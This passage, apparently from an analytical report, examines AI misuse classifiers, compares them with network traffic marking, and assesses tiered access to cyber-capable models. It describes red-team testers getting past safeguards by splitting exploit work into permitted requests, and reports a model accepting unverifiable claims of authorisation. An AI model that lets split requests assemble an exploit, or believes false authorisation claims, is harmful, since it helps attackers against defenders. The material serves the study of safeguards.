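Recall is harder to measure than the block rate, because a provider can only count the harmful requests it knows about. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on examples of prohibited and high-risk cybersecurity work and reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" the test, which means they flagged essentially every example. That is a good result, but the test used a fixed set of examples, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers catch a determined attacker who rewords requests after a refusal.

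The way a company collects test examples can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. For a separate test on finding software flaws, Anthropic sampled real traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. The sample excluded any harmful requests the probes had missed, so the test may overstate how much the safeguards catch.

Tests with an active attacker avoid some of these problems. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get Fable 5.1 to answer 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With only 100 harmful questions tested, the true success rate on such questions could still be as high as about 3%.

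The same system card reports that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests sent through the API. Anthropic again ran the test without the classifiers, so this figure measures how often the model avoids causing harm on its own, not the classifiers' recall.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The classifier would flag about 95 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones.

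| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 5,000 | About 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of about 5,095 flags (1.9%) are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000, roughly a fiftieth of the rate in the example. Perfect recall would add only five correct flags.

These proportions affect what a provider can reasonably do after a flag. Giving 5,000 honest people a slightly weaker answer to hinder 95 harmful requests may be worthwhile, but closing all 5,095 accounts would not be. A provider needs more evidence than one flag to punish misuse.

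Bayes' rule gives the same result and shows where identity comes in:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The starting odds are 100 to 9,999,900, or about 1 to 100,000. The ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.0005 = 1,900, so the odds after a flag are about 1,900 to 100,000, which again gives 1.9%. Checking who the user is changes the starting odds. The next table applies the same classifier to different users, again with invented numbers.

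| User | Harmful requests before a flag | Chance that a flagged request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Verified security team | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| Average user | 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% |
| Unverified account with many earlier flags | 1 in 1,000 | 66% |

The same flag on the same text justifies very different responses to the first user and the last.

This calculation overstates the classifier's usefulness because it assumes that every group has the same false-positive rate. Professional testers send requests that look like attacks. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of criminals' requests for exploits and 90% of honest testers' requests. A flag then multiplies the odds that the sender is a criminal by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06. If one in ten unverified people who ask for an exploit is a criminal, a flag raises the chance from 10% to about 10.5%. If one in 10,000 verified testers is a criminal,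 a flag raises the chance to about one in 9,500. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups comes from the identity check.

The starting odds are only as reliable as that check. If a thief takes over a verified account, the provider keeps applying the account's favourable odds until it notices the theft.

### What better training may not fix

Some false positives, like the question about giraffes, are ordinary errors that more training data can correct. Others persist because the text doesn't contain the information the classifier needs.

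Suppose 100 people send the engineer's request with the same server code, and three of them are criminals. A classifier that reads only the text must give all 100 the same score. Allowing the request helps three criminals, and blocking it turns away 97 honest people. If a share q of the people who send a given text mean harm, the classifier's error rate on that text is at least the smaller of q and 1 − q. Better training can bring the error rate closer to that limit, but getting below it requires information from outside the text, such as the account's history or a contract for the test.

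In biology, many legitimate requests can look like harmful ones. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A request for help with that step could look the same whether it came from a drug company or a poisoner.

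Users can state their purpose in a prompt, but they can easily lie. In behavioural tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Training a model to be more suspicious would stop some liars, but it would also turn away honest users who can't prove their claims in a chat.

Informed people also disagree about which requests a classifier should block. OpenAI and Anthropic put exploit validation in different tiers, and Anthropic changed its rule on finding flaws in source code between June and September. Blocking a request could therefore be correct in August but count as a false positive a month later.

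Disagreement among reviewers limits how precisely anyone can measure errors. Suppose reviewers mislabel 1% of 10,000 harmless requests, or 100 requests. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly flag only about five. The reviewers' errors would obscure the classifier's unless someone rechecked every request on which the two disagreed.

A harmful project can also consist of harmless requests. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for published flaws. In 10 of the 11 possible breaks it reported, its testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixing a flaw, testing the fix or explaining how a type of flaw works. When the testers stated their actual goal, the safeguards blocked them.

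Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only with the help of a second, less capable model, which supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results unaided, so Fable may have added little. The classifier judged each request in these sessions correctly under Anthropic's rules, so training it to apply those rules more accurately would not have stopped the testers. Anthropic could look for such projects by linking requests across conversations, but if the second model belonged to another company, Anthropic's records would still lack the crucial steps.

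## Are network headers a more reliable basis for sorting than content?

Prompt classifiers have to examine content, but computer networks can sort traffic using only packet headers. Each packet of data begins with a header, a group of fields that routers use to handle it. A router reads these fields exactly, so it avoids the kind of error that a prompt classifier makes. But the sender or an earlier router wrote the values in those fields, so they may be false, and another router may erase them on the way.

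### How routers sort packets

A packet's headers contain the addresses of the sending and receiving machines, and port numbers that identify the program on each machine. They also contain the Differentiated Services Code Point (DSCP), a six-bit field used to request a class of treatment. Of its 64 possible values, 0 is the default and means ordinary treatment, 46 means fast forwarding for uses such as phone calls, and 1 means background traffic that can wait.

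The field belongs to a system called Differentiated Services. Nichols (1998), in *Differentiated Services Field*, sets out the division of labour: devices at a network's boundary set the bits, and routers inside use them to decide how to forward each packet. Blake, Black and colleagues (1998), in *An Architecture for Differentiated Services*, describe the checks at the boundary. Suppose the engineer with the flawed server code calls a colleague over the internet, and her employer pays its internet provider for priority on calls:

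1. Her laptop or the office router writes 46 into each packet of the call.
2. The provider's edge router, where the office connects, decides whether the packet qualifies. It can use the DSCP alone or combine it with the addresses, the ports and the cable on which the packet arrived.
3. The edge router measures the traffic against the contract. For example, the office might earn sending credit at 1 megabyte per second, up to a maximum of 100 kilobytes. After a quiet spell it could send 100 kilobytes at once, and then 1 megabyte per second.
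4. The edge router delays, discards or re-marks any packets beyond that limit.
5. Routers further inside read the mark and put the packet in the matching queue. They need no record of the customer and don't have to check the mark again.

This keeps the inner routers simple and fast, but it makes them depend on the edge. The engineer's colleague could mark a huge file backup with 46, and an inner router would read that mark as accurately as a legitimate one. Blake and colleagues call this theft of service. If enough falsely marked traffic enters the fast queue, it uses up the capacity and legitimate calls get worse service.

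Edge routers must therefore assume that incoming marks may break the agreement. Blake and colleagues say that a provider can authenticate a mark by cryptography, or by knowing that a cable runs to only one customer's site and therefore who could have sent the mark. Encrypting the packet doesn't protect the mark. IPsec, a standard for securing packets, leaves the outer DSCP, the field that holds the mark, out of its integrity checks, so a router along the way can change it without being detected.

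### Marks that change on the way

A call often crosses several networks, and each operator decides what the 64 possible DSCP values in a packet's header mean on its own network. *Exploring DSCP modification pathologies in the internet* (Custura, Secchi and Fairhurst) reports tests from 2016 and 2017 that sent marked packets between more than 25,000 pairs of machines. Over 70% of the sampled paths changed marks in some way. In the tests from data centres, most values survived on fewer than 40% of paths.

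Small error rates at each step compound along a network path. In one dataset, the header mark changed at 8.4% of the steps between neighbouring routers. If the steps were independent, a 15-step path would preserve a mark only 0.916¹⁵ ≈ 27% of the time.

Many of the changes come from outdated rules. Before 1998, the first three bits formed a separate priority field, and some routers still reset them to zero. The mark for calls, 46, is 101110 in binary, so it becomes 000110, or 6, which has no standard meaning. A video-conference packet marked 34 (100010) becomes 2 (000010). Internet engineers once considered 2 as the mark for background traffic but chose 1. Using 2 could have put video calls behind file backups on paths with these routers.

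*Considerations for Assigning a New Recommended Differentiated Services Code Point (DSCP)* (Custura, Fairhurst and Secchi) lists seven ways researchers saw networks re-mark the DSCP between 2017 and 2021. Resetting the whole field to zero was more common at the edge of the internet than in its core. Some erasure is accidental. According to *A Fresh Look at ECN Traversal in the Wild* (2022), one internet provider traced the loss of two neighbouring header bits, which signal congestion, to a fault in a chip that rewrites the DSCP.

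Barik, Welzl and colleagues (2019), in *On the utility of unregulated IP DiffServ Code Point (DSCP) usage*, tested what a sender gains by setting a mark without an agreement with a provider. On about 10,000 one-way paths in June 2017, the mark for calls survived on 23%. For 28 of the 160 machines, the first router set it to zero. They also created congestion and measured delay on more than 100,000 links. About 3% of the links consistently gave marked packets a shorter delay, and about 2% gave them a longer one. So without such an agreement, a mark that survives usually makes no difference.

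Mobile networks also change marks often, but the reported rates are inconsistent. Custura and colleagues report that under 5% of values crossed the mobile networks unchanged, while Barik and colleagues cite an analysis from the same test network in which about 24% of call marks survived. Many senders don't use the field. *Barriers in Seamless QoS for Mobile Applications* (2018) found marks on only 4% of 750 million flows in a week of traffic from one mobile operator (a flow is a series of packets between the same two programs). Most of the marked flows were address lookups and network control messages.

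These measurements are several years old, and operators may have since replaced some of the faulty routers. They still show that reading a header exactly does not guarantee correct sorting.

### The evil bit

Firewalls struggle to tell malicious packets from merely unusual ones. On 1 April 2003, Bellovin's *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* proposed a joke solution that used the header's one remaining unused bit. Harmless packets would carry a 0, attack packets would carry a 1, and firewalls would drop every packet with a 1. Under the proposal, attack programs "MUST" set the bit to 1. In the security section, Bellovin warns that firewalls can't do their job if faulty components fail to set it.

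Attackers have no reason to set the evil bit, so even reading it perfectly does little to help a firewall detect attacks. If a share d of attackers set it and no innocent sender does, seeing a 0 multiplies the odds of an attack by 1 − d. When d is close to zero, the odds barely change.

Bellovin also includes a dual-use case: programs that scan other machines for weaknesses. If the scan is part of harmless research, the bit must be 0. If the scan itself is innocent but the sender ultimately plans an attack, and the target has an intrusion detection system, the bit should be 1. The packets could be identical in both cases, as could the requests that an honest tester and a criminal send to an AI model.

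Self-declaration works when lying brings no benefit. A network can accept a mark that labels traffic as background without checking it, because the mark only lowers the traffic's priority. Likewise, an AI provider doesn't need to verify a customer who asks for stricter safeguards. It does need to check claims such as "this is urgent" or "this is authorised security work", because they can get the sender priority or access that others don't have.

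### Guessing the type of traffic

If senders don't mark their traffic, or mark it falsely, a network operator can still try to identify it. The simplest clue is the port number, since many programs use a customary port. But a program can use a different one, and when a router splits a packet into fragments, the later fragments contain no port number. A network device can also inspect the content for telltale patterns, as a prompt classifier does, but encryption now hides much of it.

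This leaves the visible parts of encrypted traffic, such as addresses, packet sizes and timing. Researchers train models to infer from these which application or kind of activity produced a flow, and published scores are often very high. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the scores hold up for senders that were not in the training data.

In a common test, researchers split recorded flows at random, so one machine's traffic can appear in both the training data and the test data. A model can then do well by recognising the machine. If every video call in a collection came from the same laptop, the laptop's address would be enough to identify video calls. Yu and colleagues compared random splits with splits that kept all flows started by the same machine together, in either the training data or the test data.

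They scored the models with Macro-F1. For each type of traffic, F1 combines precision P (the share of the model's identifications that are correct) with recall R (the share of that type that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the types, here on a scale from 0 to 100. YaTC and NetMamba are large models with general training on network traffic, and LinearSVC is a much simpler method. ISCXVPN and USTC-TFC are public collections of recorded traffic.

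| Model | ISCXVPN, random split | ISCXVPN, new senders | USTC-TFC, random split | USTC-TFC, new senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearSVC | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |

On ISCXVPN, YaTC's lead over the simple method fell from 28 points in the random test to about 4 points with new senders.

A separate experiment points to addresses as a major cause. Yu and colleagues varied how many source addresses appeared in both the training and test data. Accuracy was 32 to 33 points higher when all the addresses were shared than when none were. When they hid the addresses, ports and other identifiers, the difference was only about 8 points.

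Two other papers find similar shortcuts. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) found that models can score well on the ISCX collection by learning which combinations of port and protocol belong to which application. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of an optional timestamp field that can identify a mobile app in one dataset for reasons unrelated to what the app does.

However, the common method of erasing addresses from the test data can exaggerate how much a model depends on them. Scores for YaTC and NetMamba fell by 11 to 13 points, but nearly all of the loss disappeared when Yu and colleagues also erased the addresses during training. The unfamiliar format had caused most of the drop. Separating the senders also leaves less variety to learn from, so a model trained on traffic from thousands of machines might do considerably better than 23.2. Still, a network operator can't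 assume that a model scoring 99 on a random split will be as accurate on its own customers.

### Checking a mark against behaviour

A network can also combine the two methods by letting senders declare a class and then checking whether their traffic fits it. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (Narayanan Nair and Kurup, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through long chains of calls to models and other tools. Each call waits for the one before it, so small delays add up. A priority mark for agents would help, but other senders would have a reason to claim it too.

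The scheme is for office networks and similar edge routers, and it works as follows:

1. The agent's software, or a gateway through which a company channels its agents' calls, declares a class of agent traffic. The network translates the class into a DSCP value.
2. The first few packets of a new flow go into a small probation lane, because the router hasn't yet seen enough to judge them. All flows on probation share a fixed, small part of the agents' capacity.
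3. A verifier compares the flow with the pattern expected of an agent. It uses the flow's duration and speed, the balance between sent and received data, and how evenly the packets arrive. The gateway can also report how many tool calls the agent has chained together. The verifier doesn't read the content.
4. If the flow fits, it moves to a priority queue with a fixed maximum rate.
5. If it doesn't fit, the router demotes it to a class below ordinary traffic.

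In a simulated rush, 400 agent flows and 1,500 human flows arrived at the same moment. Compared with a standard Differentiated Services setup that had no class for agents, the scheme cut the agents' average delay by 98% and raised the delay for people by 12%. Most of the gain came from giving agents their own lane, since a capped lane that accepted every mark without checking cut their delay by 94%. The 98% reduction depends on the verifier deciding immediately. With the longest verdict delay simulated, the reduction fell to 21% because most honest agent flows had ended before their verdict arrived.

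The simulated verifier wrongly accepted about 35% of false agent flows, although it rarely demoted real ones. Its most useful signal was the number of chained tool calls, which comes from the gateway, not the packets. Without that count, the verifier accepted 46% of false flows even after seeing each flow in full.

Narayanan Nair and Kurup then used Linux's real traffic-control software. They added 20 large data transfers, falsely marked as agent traffic, to the traffic from 180 honest agent sessions.

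| Setup, with 20 false flows | Average delay for agents | Average delay for people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Differentiated Services | 0.62 ms | 0.65 ms |
| Agent lane without verification | 19.9 ms | 0.059 ms |
| Agent lane with verification | 0.30 ms | 0.056 ms |

Without verification, the honest agents would have been better off with no special lane. The false flows entered the lane and raised total demand to about 150 megabits per second, against a cap of 60. The cap protected everyone outside the lane but not the agents inside it. With verification, the router demoted all 100 false transfers over five runs and none of the 900 honest agent sessions in the rush. It made half of the demotions within 36 milliseconds of a flow's first data.

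Narayanan Nair and Kurup tested the verifier on better imitations by adding six false flows to each run that copied an agent's message pattern. It caught none of the 30. A version trained on such imitations would have caught only a third of them.

The verifier's accuracy also depended on the network where it was trained. When round-trip delays of 80 or 150 milliseconds were added, plausible for a distant server, a verifier trained without delay accepted every human flow and every bulk transfer as agent traffic. Retraining helped only partly. All of this traffic was artificial, and the same program generated both the training and test flows, so the verifier's perfect record against the large transfers probably overstates its accuracy.

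A network may not need to judge senders' claims. Linux also includes a scheduler that ignores marks, so faking them has no effect. It gives each flow its own queue and shares the capacity fairly. At its strictest setting, it held agents' delay to 3.80 milliseconds during the same flood and delayed the false flows by about 122 milliseconds. However, people waited much longer than under the agent scheme, 2.33 milliseconds compared with 0.059.

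### Headers, traffic and prompts compared

| | DSCP mark | Inferred traffic type | Prompt content |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system reads | Six bits in the header | Addresses, ports, packet sizes and timing | The prompt, the answer and sometimes the model's internal state |
| Who can falsify it | The sender or any router on the path | A sender who imitates another type of traffic | A user who rewords, splits or disguises a request, or lies about its purpose |
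| Measured errors | Almost none in reading, but over 70% of sampled paths changed some marks | Macro-F1 fell from 78.3 to 23.2 for new senders in one test, and from 99.1 to 75.2 in another | Published flag rates run from 0.03% of traffic to nearly 5% of sessions and mix correct flags with mistakes |
| Cost of accepting a false claim | Other people's traffic waits longer | Other people's traffic waits longer | The user may get help with an attack |
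| Cost of rejecting a true claim | A call may stutter | An honest flow may end up behind ordinary traffic | An honest user gets a refusal or a weaker answer |

The error figures measure different things, so they can't show which method is most accurate. A DSCP mark is the easiest of the three to read and also the easiest to fake, since the sender only has to write a number. Faking a traffic pattern takes more work, and disguising a prompt can make the model's answer worse.

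When a header is reliable, it is usually because the network operator knows who sent it. The edge router accepts the mark on the engineer's call because the call arrived on her employer's cable, under her employer's contract. An unverified mark from a stranger is about as reliable as the words "I have permission" in a prompt.

### The AI equivalent of a trustworthy header

The closest AI equivalent is a declaration tied to a verified account, such as OpenAI's per-request Daybreak switch, where the approved account serves the same purpose as the cable.

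In one respect, the AI version is more dependable than a DSCP. A packet may cross networks run by companies that have no agreement with each other, while a customer's request usually goes straight to OpenAI, which acts on it. OpenAI also forbids approved customers to resell their access or pass other people's requests through it. If they comply, each account identifies one known customer, much as a private cable does, but a customer who secretly let outsiders use the account would undermine the check.

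Authentication has the same limit in both settings. Narayanan Nair and Kurup considered having a trusted gateway cryptographically sign each agent's mark. They point out that a signature proves who sent the traffic but not what it does, so an authorised agent could still send a bulk transfer under the agent mark. Similarly, a member of an approved security team could declare an attack on a competitor to be defensive work.

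Network operators also check whether traffic behaves as its header says it will, which is harder to do in AI. A network class describes the traffic itself, so a router can measure whether a flow labelled light and steady really is. But "authorised" describes a relationship between the user and the owner of a system, which the text of a request doesn't show.

Successful imitation also gains less in the network case. To pass as an agent, a bulk transfer has to behave more like one, which means giving up much of the capacity it was meant to take. The 30 imitations that fooled the verifier didn't fill the lane, and honest agents still waited only about half a millisecond. A criminal who passes as an honest tester, by contrast, gets the whole exploit.

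These differences matter because a network class provides speed, while an AI tier can also give access to more capabilities. When senders lie to get faster service, the harm is proportional to the volume of their traffic, so a network can limit the damage without identifying who lied. In the Linux tests, the agent lane could use at most 60 of the link's 200 megabits per second, which left 70% of the link for everyone else no matter how many senders lied.

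A cap on AI requests gives much weaker protection, because one good answer may be all an attacker needs. In Anthropic's test of simulated attacks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 68% of trials with Red Team Access. If attempts were independent, an attacker limited to two would still have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.32² ≈ 0.90). The comparison with networks works better for tiers that sell only speed, such as Anthropic's fast mode. Those tiers raise the same question as net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all traffic alike.

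The other problem is that an AI provider may catch a false declaration too late. A router can let a suspicious flow through for a few milliseconds, decide that its mark is false and demote it, and the queue soon recovers. A provider can close the user's account, but it can't take back an exploit the user has already copied. For a dangerous capability, the provider therefore has to check both the account and the request before answering, even though the request is the part it reads least reliably.

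## Does tiered access reduce misuse?

Checking both the account and the request costs a provider money and frustrates its customers. Providers justify this by claiming that tiers keep dangerous abilities away from attackers and give defenders time to repair their systems. Anthropic says Project Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. There is far more evidence about defenders than about attackers, because defenders have reasons to publish what they find.

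### What Project Glasswing found

Glasswing began in April with a dozen named organisations, including Anthropic, and more than 40 others. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, for a total of roughly 200. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the new partners came from more than 15 countries and strengthened the programme in energy, water and healthcare. Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic later let them warn regulators, other companies and the public, which matters because many products share the same code.

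By late May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. An example from Anthropic suggests the restricted model made a difference. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by those factors alone.

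The largest figures came in October, when CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

The figure of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* lists 33 respondents, an average of about 3,900 flaws each. Anthropic expects the true impact to be "at least five times higher", according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The respondents were about a sixth of the 200 partners, so a total six times higher would mean that the others found just as many flaws on average. That is doubtful, because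 most partners joined only in June and had less time to search, and those with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches for the roughly 134,500 flaws, or about seven patches per 100 flaws. One patch can repair several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed may be somewhat higher.

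Anthropic publishes a ledger of the open-source figures, which shows where the work is held up. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, analyses the ledger as it stood on 2 November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project. The table combines VulnCheck's totals with a breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

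| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models report a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Anthropic lists it in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| It is neither a duplicate nor withdrawn | 5,276 |
| Anthropic has told the maintainers | 5,083 |
| The ledger marks it as fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are about 4% of the findings that maintainers have been told about. Critics often cite 0.6%, which is the share of all findings, but that comparison is less fair because most findings never reach maintainers. People have to check them first, and in October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

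The ledger probably misses some fixes. Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 4,613 findings and 15 fixes. At that rate, maintainers would need about 49 years to clear the flaws they already know about, but the rate probably reflects gaps in the ledger more than slow maintainers. Even if the true number of fixes were double the ledger's, more than 90% of the reported flaws would still be open.

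Some of the reports are also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck cites this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's rate describes findings that people have checked, while the curl reports came from a new service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Volunteers still have to read all 34 reports, including the wrong ones.

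Severity ratings have a similar problem. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If Claude also rated the 33,000 serious flaws, and overstated their severity to the same degree, the number of serious flaws would be about 18,500.

Companies can patch flaws faster in their own code. In three weeks this spring, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This is weak support for tiered access, because Opus 4.7 was a public model. Some of the benefit of AI for defence evidently doesn't require a restricted tier.

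A published patch protects only the users who install it. An attacker can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview can turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. If attackers have a similar model, a company that installs updates once a month will be exposed for most of that month.

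### Did defenders gain a lead?

Glasswing gave its partners a head start in finding flaws, but they have repaired only a small share of what they found. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It then began offering on-site engineers as well as models to operators of power grids and water systems, which is a sensible response to a shortage of people.

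In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic withholds details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. This is standard practice in the industry, but it prevents outsiders from checking the largest numbers.

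VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited only two, and concluded that the danger was overstated. But attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if defenders had fixed them first. The count also leaves out flaws that Anthropic is keeping secret and attacks that nobody noticed. Measuring the effect on misuse would require comparing attacks on Glasswing partners with attacks on similar organisations outside the programme.

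### How attackers could enter a trusted tier

It is harder to assess how well tiered access keeps attackers out. A tier keeps them out only if they can't get approved themselves and can't borrow or buy approved access. The table matches the main weak points to the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

| Weak point | Main controls | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| False application | Identity checks, evidence of past security work | A genuine firm with a harmful purpose |
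| Stolen account | Phishing-resistant login, short-lived or banned API keys | A compromised computer on which the user has already logged in |
| Shared account | Named users, seat limits, company-controlled devices | An approved user who passes on the answers |
| Insider | Background checks, monitoring, data retention | Harmful requests that resemble the person's normal work |
| Resale | Bans on serving outside customers, registered network addresses | A reseller who sends customers' requests from its own approved systems |

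Phishing usually lures someone to a fake login page that collects their password. A hardware security key prevents this because it holds a secret that never leaves the device. When the user logs in, the key uses the secret to sign a message tied to the website's address. A fake site has a different address, so the real site rejects the signature. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have such a key and doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone, which its owner might copy to other devices. If a user switches off the extra security, they can lose their approval and must verify their identity again. Someone who uses a recovery key to get back into an account must wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice.

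Anyone who copies an API key can use the model without logging in. Anthropic currently allows keys in Defense Access, its entry tier, only if they expire within seven days. A thief who stole one at a random moment would have 3.5 days to use it on average, whereas a permanent key could keep working for months if nobody noticed the theft. In the Claude Console, the two higher tiers already require customers to switch keys off, and Defense Access will do the same on 15 December. Once keys are off, a company's software must prove its identity to get a temporary credential. These rules limit how much a thief can do, but a thief could still copy a single exploit in much less than 3.5 days.

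The higher tiers require organisations to use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network connections, run background checks and limit access to members of the team named in their application. For most of these controls, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that they are in place, so a careless applicant could claim controls it doesn't have. The limits of 75 and 25 users cap how many people can get in through one mistaken approval, but they don't restrict what each person can do.

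Approved firms need separate permission to serve customers, and Anthropic can remove firms that do so without it. Without this rule, an approved firm could sell access to people Anthropic had never checked. A provider can enforce the rule only if it notices the resale, for example when an account's requests suddenly multiply or come from unfamiliar places.

Data retention and monitoring support all the other controls. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it store their prompts and answers, which reduces their privacy, and by default staff must be able to review what the automatic monitors flag. Stored records can expose a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests. They also help establish whether the account's owner or someone who had stolen access to the account was responsible. Records can help prevent further misuse, though they come too late to stop the first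 instance.

A check can also fail without anyone lying. For example, OpenAI had a technical fault in verifying Daybreak Blue users. The company's notice doesn't include the number of accounts involved.

### The Mythos Preview case

The clearest public example of unauthorised access to a restricted model happened on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says that members of a private Discord group got in using the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, along with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI recruitment company. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that the leak and the group's knowledge of how Anthropic had set up other models helped them guess Mythos's online location.

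The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond an outside vendor's systems. Both articles rely on the same Bloomberg report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Controls that tie an account to a particular device or network would have been the most likely to stop this group, because the other members would have been using their own computers. An identity check on the contractor wouldn't have helped, since the contractor was a real person who had permission, and a request for a simple website would have given a cybersecurity classifier nothing to flag. Applying the same rules to contractors matters as much as applying them to customers, but a tier's published conditions may not mention contractors.

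There is little public evidence on how often unauthorised access happens, and one reported case can't show whether it is rare. Flare, a security company, wrote in May in *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* (2026) that no public reporting showed criminals or hostile states with access to Mythos. That is mildly reassuring, but a capable state would try to stay hidden, and a company that discovers an intruder may have reasons to keep quiet.

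### How long does a restriction last?

An attacker who can't get access to a tier can use another model. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. When it later expanded Glasswing, it predicted that rivals would have such models in six to twelve months. It warned that those models might have weaker safeguards.

Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to control. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. If the open-weight lag holds, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, about six or seven months after its April announcement.

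A restriction therefore buys time, and how much that time is worth depends on how fast models improve. IAPS cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. If that rate applies to both open and closed models, a lag of 6.5 months means the closed models are ahead by a factor of:

2^(6.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 3.1

With the older doubling time, the factor would be only about 1.8. So even if open-weight developers stay the same number of months behind, the gap in ability can grow, and a tier may withhold more from attackers than before. The calculation is rough because an attacker cares about whether a model can break into a particular target, and the older model may already be good enough for an easy one.

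Defenders have plenty of time to fix one flaw in 6.5 months. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious one. But 6.5 months is far too short for a small team that receives hundreds of reports, which is why some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Open-weight developers can also limit what they release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the model kept about 83% of the improvement. Moonshot made the weights public in early November.

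The result fits the experiments by Roland and colleagues, in which models trained without texts on a restricted subject still learned a lot about it. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for everyone. Someone who downloads Kimi can also train it further on the missing material. That takes more effort than removing a model's trained refusals, but Moonshot can't prevent it.

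### When does it pay to open a tier?

A provider could keep its strongest model from everyone, but then honest defenders would lose too. A simple test compares what honest users gain from access with the harm that malicious ones add. Opening a tier pays when:

(1 − q)B > q · H · u

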